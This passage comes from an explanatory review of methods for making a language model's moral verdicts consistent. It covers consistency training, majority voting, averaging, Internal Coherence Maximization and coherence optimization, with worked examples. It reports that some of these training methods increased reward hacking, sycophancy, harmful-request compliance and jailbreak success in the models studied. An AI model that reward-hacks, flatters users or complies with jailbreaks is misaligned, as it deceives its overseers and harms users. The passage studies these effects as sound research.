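They propose that consistency training weakens brittle faults, which disappear when the prompt changes a little, and strengthens stable ones. To support this, they compare the replies of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The two models' replies differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models' replies to the same prompt, while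 the hypothesis is about how one model's replies vary across versions of a prompt.

Africa and Mani also test whether the harm comes from choosing among replies. They prove that keeping the highest-scoring of several sampled replies increases misbehaviour if misbehaviour becomes more likely as the score rises, and reduces it if misbehaviour becomes less likely. In most of their data, however, the rate of misbehaviour varied by less than 10 points from the lowest scores to the highest. In a test on reward hacking, taking a single reply worked about as well as choosing among as many as 16.

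For the brittle faults, much of the improvement seems to come from retraining a model on its own replies, regardless of how those replies are selected. Plain self-training, with one reply per prompt and no scoring, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points. It left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7), while Self-Confidence raised it by 4.2 points and Self-Refinement by 7.8. Africa and Mani conclude that selection and refinement cause the rise in sycophancy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because sycophancy also rose under ACT and BCT, which don't select among replies.

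Labels from a stronger model did not reliably help. In one reward-hacking experiment, replacing up to half of the labels with replies from the original 8-billion-parameter assistant reduced reward hacking further, but replies from the stronger 70-billion-parameter assistant made the training less effective. The training may also increase reward hacking in larger models. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking grew while emergent misalignment disappeared, although these results rest on one run per condition. On a separate test of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

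None of these runs involved a moral dilemma, and the researchers had planted the faults. For a moral counterpart, suppose a model favours whoever tells the story, and researchers always use the narrator's telling as the reference. Training would then teach the model to favour that person in the third-person retellings too.

Consistency training can also change answers to prompts that none of the pairs resemble. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its replies. Signs of frustration nearly vanished, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 0.49 to 0.87. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even with dangerous requests it should refuse. BCT on jailbreaks had a helpful side effect, cutting a measure of sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42.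 But jailbreak success itself stayed at about its starting level (0.51), whereas Irpan and colleagues reported a large drop for the same model on a different set of jailbreaks. These effects come from a single model and depend heavily on the training data, but they suggest that a model trained to disregard a friend's complaint in one set of stories could start to disregard complaints that matter.

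### Taking a vote

A majority vote over prompt formats removes the need for a clean prompt. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) put one question to a model in several formats and record the most probable answer under each. If more than half of the formats yield the same answer, it becomes the label for all of them; otherwise, the method skips the question during training.

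The loss has two main terms. The first, a cross-entropy term like the one in BCT, raises the probability of the majority answer under every format. The second averages the probabilities from the formats that gave the majority answer most confidently and pulls the remaining formats towards that average. The pull strengthens, up to a limit, as the gap widens. A smaller term draws the confident formats closer to one another.

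In the broken-promise case, the neutral and promise-breaker's wordings both favour "permissible", so that answer wins by two to one. The first part of the loss pushes all three verdicts towards 1. The second part pulls the friend's verdict from 0.10 towards about 0.58, the average of 0.55 and 0.60. The strength of the friend's objection does not affect the label, which would be the same at 0.49 or 0.01. But a fall from 0.55 to 0.49 in the neutral wording would reverse the label, because two of the three verdicts would then be below 0.5.

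Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 language tasks with known answers, such as choosing the sensible ending to a story, using 4 to 15 formats for each. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, average agreement between formats rose by 11.6 points. Average F1, an accuracy measure that penalises a model for neglecting one of the possible answers, rose by 8.9 points. Such gains can depend on the model family, so the researchers repeated the test with a small Llama model, where agreement rose by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0. In Qwen, the cross-entropy term alone produced almost all of the benefit, so the vote matters more than the second part of the loss.

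The method relies on the majority answer usually being right, and on some tasks it wasn't. The majority labels scored 92.8 on a task about causes and effects but only 1.2 on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. There, 99.6% of the questions had a strict majority. The model probably gave the same answer nearly every time, whatever the sentences. After training, agreement on this task rose from 85.0 to 87.0, while the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Such a failure would be harder to detect in moral dilemmas because they have no answer key.

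Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, so a question's own label only partly determines the model's final answer to it. On a task about completing short passages, the majority labels scored 37.8 on one set of questions, yet the trained model averaged 70.3 on another. Across 80 pairings of a training task with a different test task, agreement rose by an average of 7.5 points. Votes on unrelated cases may therefore change a moral verdict.

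### Voting over samples can widen the conflict

Training can also use the majority answer among repeated samples for a single prompt. Hejabi and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2023) sampled many worked solutions to each problem, kept those that reached the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. This raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by up to 7.7%. Reinforcement learning can use the same vote by rewarding each sampled answer that matches the majority.

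Training toward the majority answer helps when a model reaches the right answer more often than any wrong one. It doesn't reconcile two wordings, because each wording gets its own vote. If a model samples three answers, the chance that at least two are "permissible" is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single answer is "permissible". This comes to 0.57 for the neutral wording, 0.65 for the promise-breaker's and 0.03 for the friend's. If training moved each wording's p to these values, the verdicts would be more stable under resampling, but the gap between the promise-breaker's wording and the friend's would grow from 0.50 to 0.62.

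Pooling the samples gives a single target that differs from the vote over wordings. With 100 answers under each wording, the model would say "permissible" about 55, 60 and 10 times, or 125 out of 300. "Impermissible" wins this count, although "permissible" wins when each wording counts as one vote.

### Taking an average

The pooled count measures the arithmetic mean of the verdicts, (0.55 + 0.60 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.42. An earlier method, swarm distillation, trains towards this mean by having each format teach the others. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), which measures how poorly a distribution p stands in for a distribution q. Hejabi and colleagues show why the mean emerges. Let q₁ to q_K be the verdicts under the K wordings, p the verdict that training adjusts, and q̄ the arithmetic mean. Then

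Σᵢ KL(qᵢ‖p) = K · KL(q̄‖p) + Σᵢ KL(qᵢ‖q̄)

The last sum doesn't contain p, so training can reduce only the first term, which reaches zero when p equals the mean.

Putting p first in each divergence leads to the normalised geometric mean instead. To compute it, multiply the three probabilities of "permissible" and take the cube root, which gives 0.321. The same steps for "impermissible" (0.45, 0.40 and 0.90) give 0.545. Dividing 0.321 by the sum of the two, Z = 0.866, yields 0.37. If g is the resulting distribution, then

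Σᵢ KL(p‖qᵢ) = K · KL(p‖g) − K log Z

and again only the first term depends on p, so the total is lowest when p equals g.

An extreme verdict under one wording affects the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, because the two divergences penalise different errors. The first mainly penalises p for giving low probability to an answer that is likely under some wording. The second penalises p for giving high probability to an answer that is very unlikely under some wording. If the probability under the friend's telling were 0.01 instead of 0.10, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.42 to 0.39, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.37 to 0.21.

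| Target | Probability of "permissible" | Favoured verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording as reference | 0.55 | permissible |
| Promise-breaker's wording as reference | 0.60 | permissible |
| Friend's wording as reference | 0.10 | impermissible |
| Majority of the three wordings | 1 | permissible |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.42 | impermissible |
| Normalised geometric mean | 0.37 | impermissible |

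The table shows where each rule would lead if training reached its target exactly, with the reference verdicts copied as probabilities. The starting dispositions are the same in every row, so the difference in outcome depends on the choice of rule.

Averaging has worked poorly in practice. In the Qwen tests, swarm distillation reduced average agreement by 0.4 points and raised the F1 score by only 1.4. Hejabi and colleagues suspect that the model fits itself to a mixture that includes low-quality answers. Another possible reason is that an average often lies near 0.5, where even tiny remaining differences count as disagreements if a test compares only the most probable answers.

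### Whether a moral question has a clean wording

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to choose the clean prompts and how to alter them. This choice is fairly easy for exam questions and jailbreaks. Some moral prompts also have an obvious clean version. Suppose a user describes how a neighbour broke a promise, adds "I think he did nothing wrong", and asks for a verdict. Removing the remark doesn't change the neighbour's act or motives.

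If two users report identical facts and opposite opinions, a model that agrees with both contradicts itself, whichever user is right. The case for removing the user's opinion therefore doesn't depend on knowing the correct verdict. Another person's moral opinion may be evidence, especially if that person has thought hard about the matter, but a model that simply adopts the user's opinion gives them nothing they didn't already have. The case for removing the opinion is weaker when the user is a party to the conflict, like the man in the Earl Grey dispute, whose claim of innocence was some evidence about him.

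Standpoint is harder to remove, since every version of a story selects some facts and puts them in some order. Rewriting the story in the third person removes the word "I", but the writer must still choose whether to begin with the stranger in need or the friend left waiting. That choice matters in practice, since changes in point of view reversed about a quarter of verdicts on the Reddit posts. The middle value of 0.55 also doesn't show that the hypothetical neutral wording is fair, because a version that leaves out the friend's wait would be biased even if it produced a moderate verdict.

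The most promising fix is to write a reference account that includes every fact either party considers important, as long as the other would accept it as true. This addresses omissions without requiring agreement about who was right. Emphasis and order could still affect the verdict, but a researcher could vary them and check that the verdict holds. The added facts can also change the case, so the fuller account may well produce a verdict outside the range of the original verdicts.

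Voting and averaging don't require a single reference answer, but someone still has to choose which wordings to include. With one telling by the promise-breaker and one by the friend, the verdicts are 0.60 and 0.10. There is no majority, so Flip-Flop Consistency skips the case, while the two means are 0.35 and 0.29. Adding the neutral telling creates a majority for "permissible". Using four tellings by the promise-breaker, one neutral telling and one by the friend would raise even the arithmetic mean to 0.51. A researcher who collects wordings from a forum where only one side posts could get this result unintentionally.

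Developers could limit the damage by training only on cases where the neutral reference, the majority and both averages favour the same verdict. A case with starting values of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30 would pass, since all four rules favour "permissible". The broken promise case would fail, so the model would keep contradicting itself about it. The skipped cases would tend to be those in which the parties' accounts differ most, where a user is also most likely to get a different answer by telling the story differently.

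## Training toward verdicts that predict one another

Copying a reference answer, voting and averaging are suited to reconciling verdicts on different wordings of the same case. The three kind lies in the hypothetical example are different acts, so a method for reconciling the verdicts on them has to consider how each verdict bears on the others. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) labels a whole collection of claims and searches for the labels that best predict one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* as a way to train base models on tasks that people can't label reliably. They tested it mainly on mathematics, factual questions and comparisons of chatbot replies, and Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) have since applied it to moral judgments.

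### Scoring a set of labels

ICM takes claims such as "praising a friend's bad dinner is permissible" and labels each one true or false. To score the labels, it hides one of them, gives the base model all the other labelled claims as a prompt, and records the probability of the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

M(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

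Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and D is the labelled set. Wen and colleagues call this sum mutual predictability. It would reach its maximum of zero if the model could infer every label with certainty from the rest.

Labels that follow a single idea score well because the model can infer the idea from the examples in the prompt. If flattering toasts and polite thanks for ugly presents are already labeled acceptable, the model can probably guess the label for the dinner. A verdict that doesn't fit the pattern lowers the score even if it contradicts none of the others, so ICM may change it.

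On its own, mutual predictability would reward giving every claim the same label. When every claim in a prompt is labeled "true", a language model tends to continue the pattern, whatever the next claim is about. If it gave "true" a probability of 0.99 each time, a set of 100 claims would score 100 × ln 0.99, or about −1. Sensible labels that the model could infer with a probability of 0.85 each would score lower, at about −16.

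To block this solution, Wen and colleagues add simple checks for contradictions. Two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A. When the data include each comparison along with its reverse, labelling everything "true" produces a contradiction in every pair. The full score is

U(D) = α · M(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts the contradictions and α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

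The paper illustrates this with four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two compare cheating on a program's tests with writing correct code, again in both directions. The checks rule out all but four of the 16 possible ways to label the claims true or false. One of the remaining labellings favours honesty and correct code, and another favours lying and cheating. Both are free of contradiction, but the first scores higher because it fits what the model has already learned about harmlessness.

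### Searching for the best labels

A set of 100 claims has 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM therefore uses a form of simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on so that it doesn't get stuck. It proceeds as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Draw a claim, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that a consistency check connects to claims already in the set. Labelled claims can come up again, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
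3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current set.
4. Repair any contradictions this creates, using a routine called ConsistencyFix.
5. Keep the result if it raises U. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the result with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search proceeds.

The temperature at step n is 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n). When α is 50, a change that lowers M by 0.1 lowers U by 5. If the logarithm is natural, ICM would accept such a change 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth.

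Each newly labelled claim adds a zero or negative term to M, so under the formula as written, it raises the score only if it makes the other labels easier to predict. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues suggest in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that ICM may therefore label easy claims first and use them as examples for harder ones. On moral questions, uncontroversial verdicts would then shape the contested ones. But when they added this preference for confident labels to a simpler method, it helped little.

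### ConsistencyFix decides which label changes

ConsistencyFix resolves contradictions by an explicit rule. It picks a contradictory pair, lists every consistent way to label the two claims, calculates U for the whole set under each option, and selects the option with the highest U.

Suppose a researcher adds a check requiring the same verdict on the dinner and the manuscript. The current labels mark the first lie permissible and the second wrong, so the routine compares "both permissible" with "both wrong". The comparison includes both the model's confidence about the two lies and how well it can predict every other label under each option. If the terms for the two lies favour "both permissible" by 0.54, but that option lowers the probability of each of 20 other labels from 0.90 to 0.87, its score falls by 20 × ln(0.90/0.87), or 0.68. Because 0.68 is greater than 0.54, the routine chooses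 "both wrong", and the verdict on the dinner changes to wrong.

ICM repairs contradictions before it decides whether to keep a new label, so one new label can lead it to overturn several existing labels that agree with one another. Wen and colleagues designed it this way so that a correct label could enter a set full of consistent mistakes. An incorrect label that happens to fit the rest of the set could enter in the same way.

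ConsistencyFix can't resolve a conflict by drawing a distinction between the cases, because people write the consistency checks and the routine can't drop one. If the researcher is wrong to treat the dinner and the manuscript as morally alike, the routine will still change one of the verdicts.

The published formula also gives contradictions little weight. It counts each contradictory pair twice, for a penalty of 2 points. With α at 50, that penalty equals a fall of 0.04 in M, the same as when the probability of one label drops from 0.80 to 0.77. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising U left many contradictions in place and decided to repair them actively. Even then, the published routine adopts its chosen repair only if U rises, so a contradiction could survive if removing it made the labels much less predictable. Still, the checks seem to have mattered more than the formula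 suggests. When Wen and colleagues removed the checks from the comparisons of chatbot replies, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label.

A faster version of ICM, used for larger datasets, has a different repair rule. It fine-tunes the model on most of the labelled data, relabels the rest, and repeats this for each part of the data. Within each group of connected claims, it then keeps the label the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it. In the example of the kind lies, the model labels the dinner lie permissible with a probability of 0.80, and the manuscript and report lies wrong with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.75. The dinner label has the highest probability, so all three lies are labelled permissible. Adding ten more lies labelled wrong with a probability of 0.79 would not change this result, though it might well do so under the original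 rule.

### How well it works

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama base models on the labels ICM produced. The models checked solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On Alpaca, a dataset for judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, they reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels. The researchers also used the faster version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

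ICM can only draw out ideas that come readily to the model. In a test where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. Its errors also appear to be systematic. Its labels were more useful for prompting than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a closer fit with the model's understanding of the task.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing these results with the official code and the same settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 items. They also found a flaw in the test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where Wen and colleagues had reported 90.9% accuracy. The consistency check used the answer key to require that two answers share a label whenever both were true or both were false, so one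 obviously false answer could determine the labels of several others.

Simpler methods did nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, and enforcing consistency after each round, closed 83 to 100%. This second method resolves contradictions in favour of the answer the model is most confident in. It may increase mutual predictability indirectly, but never calculates it. It also needs much less computation than ICM. Because ICM rescores the labelled set at every step, its computation grows with the square of the number of claims, and labelling 256 claims with a large Llama model took hours on four high-end processors.

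Wen and colleagues attribute ICM's success mainly to mutual predictability, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues credit the repeated use of predictions and the consistency checks. Present evidence does not clearly show that comparing total scores picks the right side of a contradiction more often than deferring to the most confident answer.

All these tests also had an answer key, which moral dilemmas lack. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. They wanted methods to be confident about the mathematics and noncommittal about the politics, but none they tried did this reliably. Instead of ICM, they used the method of feeding predictions back, which takes less compute. But ICM also has to label every claim true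 or false, so a 0.55 probability that an act is permissible becomes a plain "permissible" in the training data.

### Coherence as the probability of a whole set of answers

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers, one for each question, as the logarithm of its joint probability under the starting model. To calculate it, one asks the first question and notes the probability of the chosen answer. One then adds that question and answer to the prompt, asks the second question, and continues in this way:

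χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

If the model obeys the laws of probability, the sum equals log₂ p(a₁, a₂, a₃, …) whatever order the questions come in. The best set of answers is the one with the highest joint probability.

ICM is closely related but predicts each answer from all the others, not only from the earlier ones. The difference matters when answers depend strongly on one another. Suppose a model is certain that two lies are either both permissible or both wrong, and gives 99% to the first option and 1% to the second. Under either option, each verdict follows with certainty from the other, so mutual predictability is at its maximum of zero for both. But the joint probability of the first option is 99 times that of the second. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree approximately when there are many questions and each is only weakly related to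 the rest. They also point to a parallel dispute about reflective equilibrium, in which some philosophers worry that judgments that support one another are circular.

A set of answers with higher joint probability also has a shorter description. An efficient code uses shorter strings for likelier messages, with about log₂(1/p) bits for a message of probability p. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one that takes the fewest bits to write in a code based on the starting model. Answers that follow from one general rule take few bits, because the rest are easy to predict once the rule is clear from the first few, but each unexpected exception adds bits.

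This biases coherence training toward simple moral views, but what counts as simple depends on the model. Permitting killing in self-defence is an exception to the rule against killing, yet it should add very little complexity, because the texts the model learned from mention it so often. An equally well-founded exception that few people have written about would add much more, and coherence training would tend to remove it.

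### When the likeliest combination contains no popular answer

The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most popular answer to any question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model gives a probability of 0.30 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining 0.70 is split equally among four combinations, in which the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 0.35, so each is more popular than mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, because each of the other four has a probability of only 0.175. The mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

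Moral verdicts are often a choice between two answers, and this reversal can then occur only with three or more cases. With two cases, if most people condemn each act, those who condemn both must outnumber those who excuse both. Suppose authors hold the following views about the three kind lies, and a model has learned these proportions exactly.

| View | Share of authors |
|---|---|
| All three lies are permissible | 30% |
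| Only praising the dinner is permissible | 17.5% |
| Only praising the manuscript is permissible | 17.5% |
| Only praising the report is permissible | 17.5% |
| All three lies are wrong | 17.5% |

A majority of 52.5% condemns each lie, yet the most common set of verdicts is that all three are excusable. Maximising coherence would therefore reverse the majority verdict on every lie. This training gives the model the outlook of the largest group of authors who agree on everything, even if most people reject that group's verdict on each case. That avoids the contradictory majorities that Betz and Richardson describe, but it gives a lot of influence to people who all hold the same views.

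Qiu and colleagues also observed that a minority of questions could influence how a model answered the rest. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job, and repeatedly had it answer each question again in light of its other answers. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed. The model eventually described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and two others gave less consistent results. They measured style, not correctness. Still, the result suggests that a few moral cases could change the verdicts on many others if they bring out a strong character in the model.

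### What the optimality theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues prove that a well-matched starting model gives the best guarantee of accuracy within a certain class of methods. These methods have correct answers to N questions and must answer others. They choose the set of answers that does best on the N known questions after subtracting a penalty for length of description. Let P be the distribution that determines the lengths, and let Q be any distribution over complete sets of answers. With probability 1 − δ, and leaving out a term that becomes negligible, the result is

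accuracy ≥ E[accuracy of a set drawn from Q] − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) · (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P))

where L = log₂(1/δ) and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out it is. (The paper prints H(Q) with the opposite sign from the one its derivation implies, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) Only the divergence KL(Q‖P) depends on P, so the guarantee is strongest when P is as close as possible to Q. Qiu and colleagues let Q be the distribution that generated the data. They then argue that a base model, having learned from an enormous sample of human text, is the closest approximation anyone can obtain.

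This guarantee covers only the worst case, and Qiu and colleagues don't claim more. A method can have the best lower bound and still do worse than others on typical problems, and they haven't compared theirs with the alternatives. The theorem also requires L to be much larger than the number of bits in the set of answers. For 1,000 moral verdicts that take half a bit each, L would have to be far above 500. If L were 5,000, the right-hand side could be positive only with more than 10,000 known answers.

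ICM uses no known answers. To cover such methods, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining text can serve as the labelled examples, so that under certain conditions maximising coherence alone is equivalent to maximising it with labelled examples. They support the conjecture with a heuristic argument but say they haven't proved it.

The theorem defines the accuracy of a set of answers as how closely it matches a set drawn at random from the distribution that generated the data. On an arithmetic problem, most writers are trying to report the same fact, so matching them is a reasonable stand-in for being right. But when the data are people's moral writings, an accurate verdict is one that a randomly chosen author would be likely to share, whether or not that author is right.

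The theorem also doesn't imply that the most coherent answers are the most accurate, even in this sense. In the table of authors above, the verdict "permissible" on all three lies matches a randomly chosen author 47.5% of the time, while "wrong" on all three matches 52.5% of the time. In the sauce example, mayonnaise on both items is the most coherent pair, but if the model's probabilities match people's actual habits, mustard and ketchup would more often match a person's choice for each item.

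Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a coherent set of beliefs may be false, as a conspiracy theory can be. They reply that the pretraining data rule out most such sets, and that the moral defence of slavery, for example, failed because it was inconsistent with the idea of universal human rights. This reply works only if the data contain that idea and the model applies it to the people in question. If most authors in a body of text assumed that only some people had rights, the exclusion would be part of the shortest description of their views. Qiu and colleagues accept that training may settle on a coherent but false set of answers when the truth is no more probable under the starting model than an average set.

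### The three kind lies under a strict link

The theory makes a definite prediction about the kind lies if we assume a strict link, meaning that all the lies must get the same verdict, and assume that the starting verdicts are independent, so that we can multiply their probabilities. The model's starting probabilities are 0.80 for praising the dinner (A), 0.30 for the manuscript (B) and 0.25 for the report (C).

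With A and B alone, the probability of "both permissible" is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and that of "both wrong" is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. The model should therefore judge both lies permissible, which changes its verdict on B. Its verdict on A stays the same because 0.80 is further from 0.5 than 0.30 is.

Adding C multiplies the first figure by 0.25 and the second by 0.75. "All permissible" now has a probability of 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06, and "all wrong" has 0.14 × 0.75 = 0.105. The model should therefore condemn all three lies, which means A is now the verdict that changes. The model's starting dispositions towards A and B are the same in both calculations, and the only difference is the decision to include the report.

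The normalised geometric mean favours the same side as multiplication in each calculation, but adding a third lie changes it less. The mean falls from 0.57 to 0.45, while multiplying and rescaling so that the two options add up to 1 lowers the probability of "permissible" from 0.63 to 0.36. A geometric mean stays within the range of the original verdicts, whereas multiplication gives increasingly confident results as cases on one side accumulate. With multiplication, a researcher could therefore produce almost any verdict on A by finding enough linked cases that point the other way. The faster version of ICM is less vulnerable to this because its rule lets the 0.80 for A prevail with or without C.

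### Where real models depart from the calculation

Independence is the less plausible of the two assumptions. Suppose the researcher includes the manuscript twice, in slightly different words, instead of adding the report, and each version has a starting verdict of 0.30. Multiplication gives 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.072 for "all permissible" and 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.098 for "all wrong". The paraphrase reverses the result, although it adds no new moral consideration. If the model recognised that the two versions were the same case, the second verdict would follow from the first with certainty, and the figures would stay at 0.24 and 0.14.

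The manuscript and the report are similar but not identical. A model that excused false praise for one piece of weak work would probably be more willing to excuse it for another. Let r be the probability that it excuses the lie about the report given that it excuses the lie about the manuscript. If the two verdicts are independent, r is 0.25. If r is 0.70 and the overall probability of excusing the lie about the report is still 0.25, the model excuses that lie only about 6% of the time when it condemns the lie about the manuscript. The probability of "all permissible" is then 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.168, and the probability of "all wrong" is 0.14 × 0.94 = 0.132.

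| Linked cases | All permissible | All wrong | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.24 | 0.14 | B |
| A, B and C, independent | 0.06 | 0.105 | A |
| A, B and a paraphrase of B, treated as independent | 0.072 | 0.098 | A |
| A, B and C, with C dependent on B (r = 0.70) | 0.168 | 0.132 | B and C |

The outcome of training depends on whether r is above or below 0.5. Above 0.5, adding the report doesn't change the verdict on the dinner. The individual verdicts of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.25 don't determine r, so they aren't enough to predict the outcome.

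A real model may not have a single joint probability distribution over its verdicts. Qiu and colleagues note that the order of examples affects both prompting and fine-tuning, and that nobody has established how large the resulting error can be. They argue that their search method is still useful because it needs only the probability of each answer given the others. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests that a model's beliefs come from a bundle of heuristics that sometimes conflict. If so, its probabilities approximate a true distribution only where the heuristics mostly agree, which seems unlikely in contested moral cases.

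Before training, a researcher could check whether the model's verdicts fit a single joint distribution. The researcher would ask about the dinner, add the verdict to the prompt, and ask about the manuscript, then repeat the test in the opposite order. If the model gives 0.80 to excusing the dinner and then 0.45 to excusing the manuscript, the joint probability of excusing both is 0.36. If it gives 0.30 to excusing the manuscript and then 0.95 to excusing the dinner, the joint probability is 0.285. A single distribution would give the same number in both orders. When the gap is large enough to change which option ranks first, the theory doesn't determine which verdict should change.

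## Which moral concept the training brings out

Different ideas can produce the same coherent verdicts. Suppose that after training, the model labels the lie about the dinner acceptable and the lies about the manuscript and the report wrong. It may have learned that false praise is wrong when the listener relies on it, or that lies about food are fine and lies about writing aren't. A researcher needs a new case to tell which, such as false praise for a trial dinner that a cook serves before opening a restaurant. The cook relies on the praise, so the lie is wrong under the first idea but acceptable under the second.

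When no label indicates which concept to use, the one that training brings out depends heavily on salience, meaning how readily a model uses a feature or concept to sort examples without being told to.

### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed a task that they expected Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept the pairs in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one, as someone who loves poems about the sun might. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than random guessing. Mentioning the sun isn't among the qualities the model associates with a good poem.

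ICM did much better when the prompt named a concept the model already knew. When it had to judge which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's, it reached about 80% accuracy. That was as high as with correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. But much of that ability was available without any search, since Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the same kind of base model by simply asking.

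The sun labels probably failed because the search was unlikely to reach them, not because they were incoherent. A model that has read 99 pairs in which the sun poem wins could probably guess the hundredth. If it gave each such label a probability of 0.95, the mutual predictability of 100 labels would be 100 × ln 0.95, or about −5. Labels based on the model's own taste might be harder to predict. With a probability of 0.80 each, they would score about −22, so the sun labels would score higher if the search reached them. But the chance that eight random starting labels all follow the sun rule is only 1 in 256, and from there the model's own guesses steer the search towards ideas it would have thought of anyway.

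The measure of coherence that Qiu and colleagues propose, the joint probability of all the labels, also takes account of how likely the concept was at the start. If we treat the model as choosing among a few concepts, then approximately

log₂ p(labels) = log₂ p(concept) + Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | concept)

where yᵢ is the label on the i-th pair. Suppose the sun rule has a starting probability of one in a million, which costs 20 bits, and the model's own taste costs almost nothing. With 50 pairs and the probabilities above, labels based on taste take 16 bits to describe and the sun labels take 24, so taste wins. With 200 pairs, the figures are 64 and 35, and the sun rule wins. The initial improbability of a concept counts only once, while its precision counts for every label. A small dataset therefore favours the concept that comes to mind first, and a large one can favour a strange rule that sorts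 the examples cleanly, at least for a search thorough enough to find it.

### Moral labels from four base models

Language models are more familiar with moral concepts than with a preference for poems about the sun. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found models' internal representations organize moral judgments in much the same way people do, even without training on moral labels. It also cautions that these representations can be brittle, and that a model's judgments about cases may not always match its abstract principles.

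*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether ICM could draw out moral judgments from four base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. The first test used 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers on everyday conduct. A typical item asks whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with the crowd workers at least 81% of the time in all four models. When asked directly, the smaller Llama had scored only slightly above chance and the larger one about 75%.

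The second test used ETHICS, a benchmark that groups its items by moral framework. Alizadeh and colleagues took 1,024 items for each of four frameworks and left out a fifth, virtue ethics. The table shows a paraphrased item from each of the four and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B when asked directly and with ICM.

| Framework | What the sample item asks | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
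| Commonsense | Was it clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat? | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology | Does not being in the mood excuse someone from preparing for a meeting? | about 58% | about 80% |
| Justice | Does cleaning the boss's house every day justify expecting a new car from her? | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two afternoons playing hide and seek was more pleasant? | 52% | 60% |

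The other models showed a similar pattern. Mistral rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense items but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian ones. The larger Llama rose from 76% to 82% on the utilitarian items.

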